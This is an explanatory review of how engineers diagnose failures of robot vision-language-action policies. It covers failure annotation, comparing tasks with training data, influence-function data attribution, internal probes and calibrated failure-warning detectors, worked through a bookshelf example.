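After ruling out the robot's hardware as the cause of a failure, an engineer looks next at the network and its training data. The search can take four steps: describe the failure, compare the task with the training data, read the network's internal activity, and watch for warning signs in later runs.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a Franka arm to take a particular book off a shelf. The arm had to pull the book horizontally if nothing lay on it and vertically if another book did. The training data contained equal numbers of each pull, but the background was more often white for horizontal pulls and more often a different colour for vertical ones. In tests against a white background, the arm succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). It often pulled horizontally even though another book lay on top, and that book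 fell. The policy was small and had been trained only on this task, so language and robot pretraining played no part in the failure.

### Describing what went wrong

An engineer can start diagnosing a failure by having a person watch the video and label it. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets out a labelling scheme called ViFailback. The annotator records whether the task failed, which frame shows that failure is coming, which step the trouble began in, what type of failure it was and why it happened. The four types are a wrong plan, such as going for the wrong object; a wrong gripper position or angle; a gripper that doesn't open or close properly; and interference by a person.

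In the book example, an annotator would mark the frame where the arm starts to pull, probably choose "wrong plan", and give the second book as the reason. The annotation would be accurate but would leave out the white background, which nobody would suspect from a single video.

Labelling by hand is slow, so Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on the labels of 4,702 recordings. It answered 93.7% of multiple-choice questions about failures correctly, compared with 54.6% for the best general model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. On open questions, graded by another language model, the fine-tuned model scored 72.6%. The general models could mostly detect a failure but not locate it. Gemini correctly judged whether the task had failed in 93% of cases but identified the step where the failure began in only 33%. Even the 93% is unimpressive, because 87% of the recordings in the full dataset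 are failures and a model that always answered "failed" would score nearly as well.

In *FailSafe* (2025), by contrast, the general model Qwen2.5-VL output "no failure" every time. Models from the same family scored 74% to 91% on this question in ViFailback, so the results seem to depend heavily on the videos and how the question is asked. A VLM trained on simulated failures classified success correctly in 91% of cases.

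The fine-tuned ViFailback model would probably score below its 93.7% on a new robot's mistakes. Of the dataset's 100 tasks, 95 appear in the training set and 22 in the test set, so at least 17 of the test tasks also appeared in training. People steered the robot in 4,995 of the 5,202 recordings, so most of the failures were made by human operators, and a policy that falls back on a memorised movement may fail differently. Still, on three tasks not in the dataset, π0.5's success rate rose from about 51% to about 74% when the ViFailback model monitored it for failures and drew corrections on the camera image. Some of this gain may have come from the additional controller or training that the robot needed to follow the drawings.

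Other researchers record how far the robot got before failing. In *PACE-Bench* (2026), 29% of OpenVLA's 110 failures happened before the gripper had made proper contact with the object. None of π0.5's ten failures happened that early, and half happened while it was placing or inserting the object. Between 15% and 26% of each model's failures didn't fit any stage. A distinction in *Spa-Bench* (2026) matters more for finding the cause. Evaluators record "wrong object" if the robot goes for the wrong target, and "grasp failure" only if it chose the right one but could not hold it.

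Breakdowns of failures by type are easy to misread because they usually give each type's share of the failures, not of all attempts. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which sorts failures on a low-cost robot arm, computes its percentages this way. Suppose a model fails 40 times in 100 attempts, half of them by choosing the wrong object and half by losing its grip. If a developer fixes all the wrong choices, the share of grip failures doubles from 50% to 100%, even though the robot loses its grip no more often than before.

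### Comparing the task with the training data

The next question is whether the training data contained the right behaviour at all. Nobody can check a million recordings by eye, so Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, automated the comparison with a method called RADAR. It puts each test task into one of three classes:

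- In-distribution: at least one demonstration starts from a similar scene and shows movements that would work in the test.
- Visually new: at least one demonstration shows movements that would work, but none of those starts from a similar scene.
- Behaviourally new: no demonstration shows movements that would work.

A different lamp usually makes a task visually new, while moving the plate makes it behaviourally new. The water robot's return trip would also be behaviourally new.

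RADAR runs the first image and the instruction of every demonstration through a VLA and stores the network's internal signals as a list of numbers. It does the same for the test task and retrieves the 20 demonstrations with the closest numbers. These signals are useful for retrieval because they tend to change more when a task needs a different movement than when only its appearance changes. A VLM then compares each retrieved demonstration with the test task, feature by feature, and chooses a class.

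Gao and colleagues tested RADAR on datasets they had assembled themselves, so they knew the correct class. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the VLM, RADAR classified 92.5% of cases correctly for picking and placing, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2% for folding a dress. More than 96% of the retrieved sets contained a demonstration of the kind needed, so the errors came mostly from the VLM, which missed small differences such as a slightly rotated bag. For the dress, it recognised only a third of the behaviourally new tasks, so an engineer who relied on it would often wrongly conclude that the data contained the right movement.

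The method can also reveal imprecise claims about which test conditions are new. Gao and colleagues applied it to a private collection of over a million demonstrations and found people in the background of some test scenes that earlier evaluators had classified as in-distribution.

RADAR would probably find a match for the bookshelf test. The link between colour and movement was only a tendency, so some demonstrations presumably show a vertical pull against a white background. RADAR would then classify the test as in-distribution or, because the researchers had rearranged the surrounding books, as visually new. Either result would rule out a movement missing from the training data. But RADAR requires only one matching demonstration, no matter how many others pair the same background with the wrong pull.

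### Tracing the failure to particular demonstrations

*TUCO* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how changes to the training data affect a model's performance. The direct method is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and test it again, but repeating this for every demonstration is impractical. Agia and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate the effect from a single trained policy.

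Suppose training gave a demonstration ξ a tiny extra weight ε. If J is the policy's average result, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, then J would change at the rate

dJ/dε = −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ)

Here ∇ℓ(ξ) is the direction in which changing the network's parameters would increase its error on ξ. The minus sign reverses that direction because extra weight on ξ makes the policy fit it better. The matrix H measures how sharply the error over the whole dataset rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so H⁻¹ converts the reversed direction into the parameter shift that the extra weight would cause. ∇J then converts that shift into a change in the average result.

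∇J can't be calculated exactly because success depends on what happens in the physical world, so Agia and colleagues estimate it from rollouts. For every action in a rollout, they calculate how much extra weight on ξ would raise that action's probability. They add up these effects and flip the total's sign if the rollout failed. The demonstration's score is the average of these totals across rollouts. For example, if the effects add up to 3 for a failed rollout and 1 for a successful one, the score is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, and the engineer should consider removing the demonstration.

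On the bookshelf, the method identified horizontal pulls against a white background as harmful. After Agia and colleagues filtered the data and retrained the policy, its success rate rose from 44% to 84%. A rival method compared the situations in failed and successful rollouts and identified the stacked book as the cause, much as a human annotator would. The retraining is good evidence that the background was the real problem, because the researchers changed only the data and most failures disappeared.

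They also tested a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the robot sliding the bin, and the rest showed it lifting the bin. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After the method traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations, a policy trained on the curated data succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. RADAR could not have found this cause, because it compares only opening images and instructions, and the bin looked the same with its weight shifted.

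Influence functions rank existing demonstrations, so they cannot identify a missing one. If no recording had shown a vertical pull, removing the lowest-scoring horizontal pulls would not have taught the robot to pull vertically. Calculating the scores also takes about as much computing as training the policy, which is a serious obstacle for large VLAs. Agia and colleagues partly avoided this by using a small policy to select the data and then fine-tuning π0 on the selection. π0 did better with the selected data than with all of it, so its broad pretraining had not prevented it from learning brittle strategies from the demonstrations.

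### Reading the network's internal activity

The training data may explain why a policy learned a shortcut, but not whether the network still encodes the information it should have used. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as an object's position, from the network's internal signals. Training the probe does not change the network.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, trained a probe to locate objects from the signals in an early layer of OpenVLA-OFT. They ran 300 LIBERO-Plus rollouts with changed object layouts and noted where the gripper first closed. In failed rollouts, it closed an average of 34.9 centimetres from the target, but the probe's estimate of the target's position was off by only 10.4 centimetres. They conclude that the network locates the object correctly and that the failures come from the part that computes the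 movement, which sends the arm to a memorised position.

This conclusion is slightly too strong. The probe's error of 10.4 centimetres is too large for a grasp and three times its error in successful rollouts, so perception had suffered too. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. But the gap between 10 and 35 centimetres suggests that much of the problem arises after perception.

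Zhang and colleagues used the probe to correct the arm's movements during a task. If the gripper closes on nothing, or rises while the object stays where it is, the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the next grasp fails in the same region, the system treats that region as a memorised position and places a virtual sphere around it. It then changes the policy's movements only as much as necessary to keep the gripper out of the sphere. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gain was for new starting poses, where success rose from 31.9% to 40.3%.

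The corrections can also do harm. Of 2,591 cases in the Goal suite, the policy succeeded both with and without corrections in 1,643, failed both ways in 724, and succeeded only with corrections in 151. In the remaining 73, it presumably succeeded only without them. All of these tests were in simulation.

Probes can also show which behaviour a policy has selected. Chen and colleagues, who redirected π0.5's arm by swapping its internal signals, altered the instruction and used such signals to identify which trained task the arm carried out. They were right in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 when they used the instruction's wording.

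The same internal symptom can have opposite causes. Park and colleagues' retrieval system gives the policy a recorded movement to adapt. At every angle they tested, one internal link between the recording and the planned movement was weaker in failed attempts. In these failures, the policy relied too little on the recording near the training angles and too much far from them. An engineer who saw only the weak link would not know whether to make the policy rely more or less on the recording. This evidence is only suggestive, because each condition had just five rollouts.

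Nobody has published a probe of the bookshelf policy. One would be useful for testing whether the book on top can be detected from the policy's internal signals. If it can, more pictures of stacked books would be unlikely to help, and the engineer should focus on how the demonstrations connect seeing the stacked books to a movement.

### A probe with a high score and many false alarms

A probe could also warn of a failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested this on five tasks from LIBERO's Long suite, with 20 attempts at each. OpenVLA succeeded in 57% of attempts with normal images and 17% when a black rectangle covered part of the view. Mahato and Ren recorded one layer's activity at every step and trained a simple probe to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from much earlier ones.

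They measured the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random step from just before a failure than to a random step from well before it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.972 on failed rollouts with the black rectangle. A check for unstable actions, which compared the policy's outputs for slightly shifted copies of the same image, had an AUROC of 0.496.

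Yet the same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout when nothing covered the image. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 ordinary rollouts with normal images failed. But a probe with a high AUROC can also raise frequent false alarms, for three reasons.

Few steps in a rollout come just before a failure. Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the steps in normal rollouts scored above it. Their figures imply about 380 steps per rollout, so a normal rollout would produce about 19 false alarms. In a failed rollout, only alarms in roughly the last 16 steps before the failure count as correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this imbalance because it always compares one pre-failure step with one normal step. The area under the precision-recall curve does, because it averages the share of flagged steps that precede a failure. On that measure the probe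 scored only 0.352.

Mahato and Ren also computed the AUROC only from failed rollouts, where the steps before a failure come later than the comparison steps. A probe that only tracked task progress could therefore score well, but it would also raise alarms late in successful rollouts. They trained and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may have learned to identify particular rollouts. When they moved the image around instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

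### Predicting failure on unfamiliar tasks

A household robot needs failure warnings even on tasks that its monitor has never seen fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the internal signals of VLAs during successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, then tests it on other tasks. When π0-FAST, a version of π0, fails at different tasks, its signals drift into the same region, so a detector can learn signs of failure that those tasks share. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, two versions of the detector averaged AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method. These values compare whole rollouts, whereas Mahato and Ren's probe compares steps, so they are little help in ranking the two methods.

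The detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal prediction. With a fixed threshold, for example, an engineer could record the highest score in each of 19 successful rollouts and set the threshold at the largest of these. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 rollouts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. *SAFE* uses a version whose threshold changes during the rollout. The guarantee requires the new rollout to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes them, and a new kitchen breaks that condition.

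A detector with few false alarms can still miss failures or catch them too late. It can even have an excellent AUROC if it responds only after the robot has dropped the cup. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed rollout before the mistake became apparent. They also chose a threshold so that at most a share α of successful rollouts trigger an alarm and at least a share β of failures trigger one in time.

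With both limits, it is possible to work out what an alarm means. If the robot fails in a share p of its rollouts, then

P(failure | alarm) ≥ pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

If a failure detector flags at most 20% of successful rollouts (α = 0.2) and at least 60% of failed ones (β = 0.6), then at least 75% of its alarms are real when the robot fails half the time. When the robot fails in 5% of rollouts, the guaranteed share is only 14%. A larger share of the same detector's alarms can therefore be false as the robot improves.

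Podolinsky and colleagues checked these limits on data from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 14 splits of simulated tasks for the main test. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every split for which VLA-TuG issued a guarantee. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those splits, depending on how strict it was, and the missed-failure limit held in 57% to 90%. An older calibration method met its false-alarm limit in at most 21% of splits. The comparison somewhat favours VLA-TuG, because it declined to issue a guarantee for four to seven of the 14 splits, while the older method always gave a threshold. However, declining is more useful to a user than issuing a guarantee that doesn't hold.

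On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, VLA-TuG was barely better than the detector from *SAFE*. Podolinsky and colleagues showed a few cases where the system paused the policy after an alarm and nudged the arm towards the right place, but they did not measure how often this works. Backtracking to an earlier step is another possible response to a warning.

### Warning signs in the movements

Some monitors use only the commands sent to the motors, so they need no access to the network. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared several warning signs based on these commands in 450 simulated rollouts. Despite the title, the three policies were small imitation policies that take no instructions: VQ-BeT (which chooses among a fixed set of movements), ACT, and a diffusion policy. The figures are AUROC values for distinguishing failed rollouts from successful ones.

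| Sign | VQ-BeT | Diffusion policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerky movement | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Movement above a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Reversals were the most reliable sign for all three. A policy that keeps changing direction is probably not making progress, whereas fast movement can just mean it is carrying out a familiar action. With the diffusion policy, rollouts that broke the speed limit were slightly more likely to succeed. Speed limits still help prevent damage, but they are a poor way to detect a failing task.

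Gupta calculated each sign over the whole rollout, including what the robot did after things had gone wrong, so the results don't show that reversals come early enough to serve as a warning. They also may not apply to VLAs. *FailureSpot* (2026), which examined π0 and OpenVLA among others, found failures in which successive action chunks were almost identical, as if the robot were stuck on one movement. It also found that different policies tend to fail in different ways.

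No monitor of this kind can detect a confident movement towards the wrong goal. When π0.5 adjusted its path and smoothly picked up the wrong grocery item in LIBERO, its commands would have looked normal. The commands for a horizontal pull at the bookshelf would probably also have looked normal until the second book fell.

### Is unfamiliar input a good alarm?

*SAFE* argues that raising an alarm whenever the input looks unlike the training data is too strict for a general robot, which will constantly meet new tasks and should manage some of them. Mahato and Ren's results support this view. When they changed the colours of the camera image, OpenVLA did not fail once in 100 rollouts, although it failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with normal images. An alarm based on novelty would have flagged the successful rollouts with altered colours and missed the failures with normal images. It is puzzling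 that OpenVLA failed less often with altered colours from the same starting positions, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

Podolinsky and colleagues' comparison gives firmer evidence about alarms based on similarity to past data. Two of their rival detectors score each step by how much closer the internal signals at that step are to those from failed training steps than to those from successful ones. The table gives the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20%.

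| Detector | Familiar tasks | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| Euclidean distance | 68.5 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| *SAFE* (one version) | 62.5 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |

The distance measures work best on familiar tasks and are no better than random alarms on new skills, where a warning would be most valuable. When every attempt is far from the training data, distance no longer separates the attempts that will fail from those that will succeed. The trained detectors also lose accuracy on new skills, but not all of it.

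The white background at the bookshelf misled the policy because it was familiar, so a novelty alarm would probably not have gone off. RADAR classifies the kind of novelty before a run, which is more informative than a general measure of strangeness, since a task that needs a movement missing from the training data is more concerning than new curtains. Unfamiliar input is also a good reason to distrust the monitor, because the engineer calibrated its threshold on familiar rollouts and its guarantee no longer applies.
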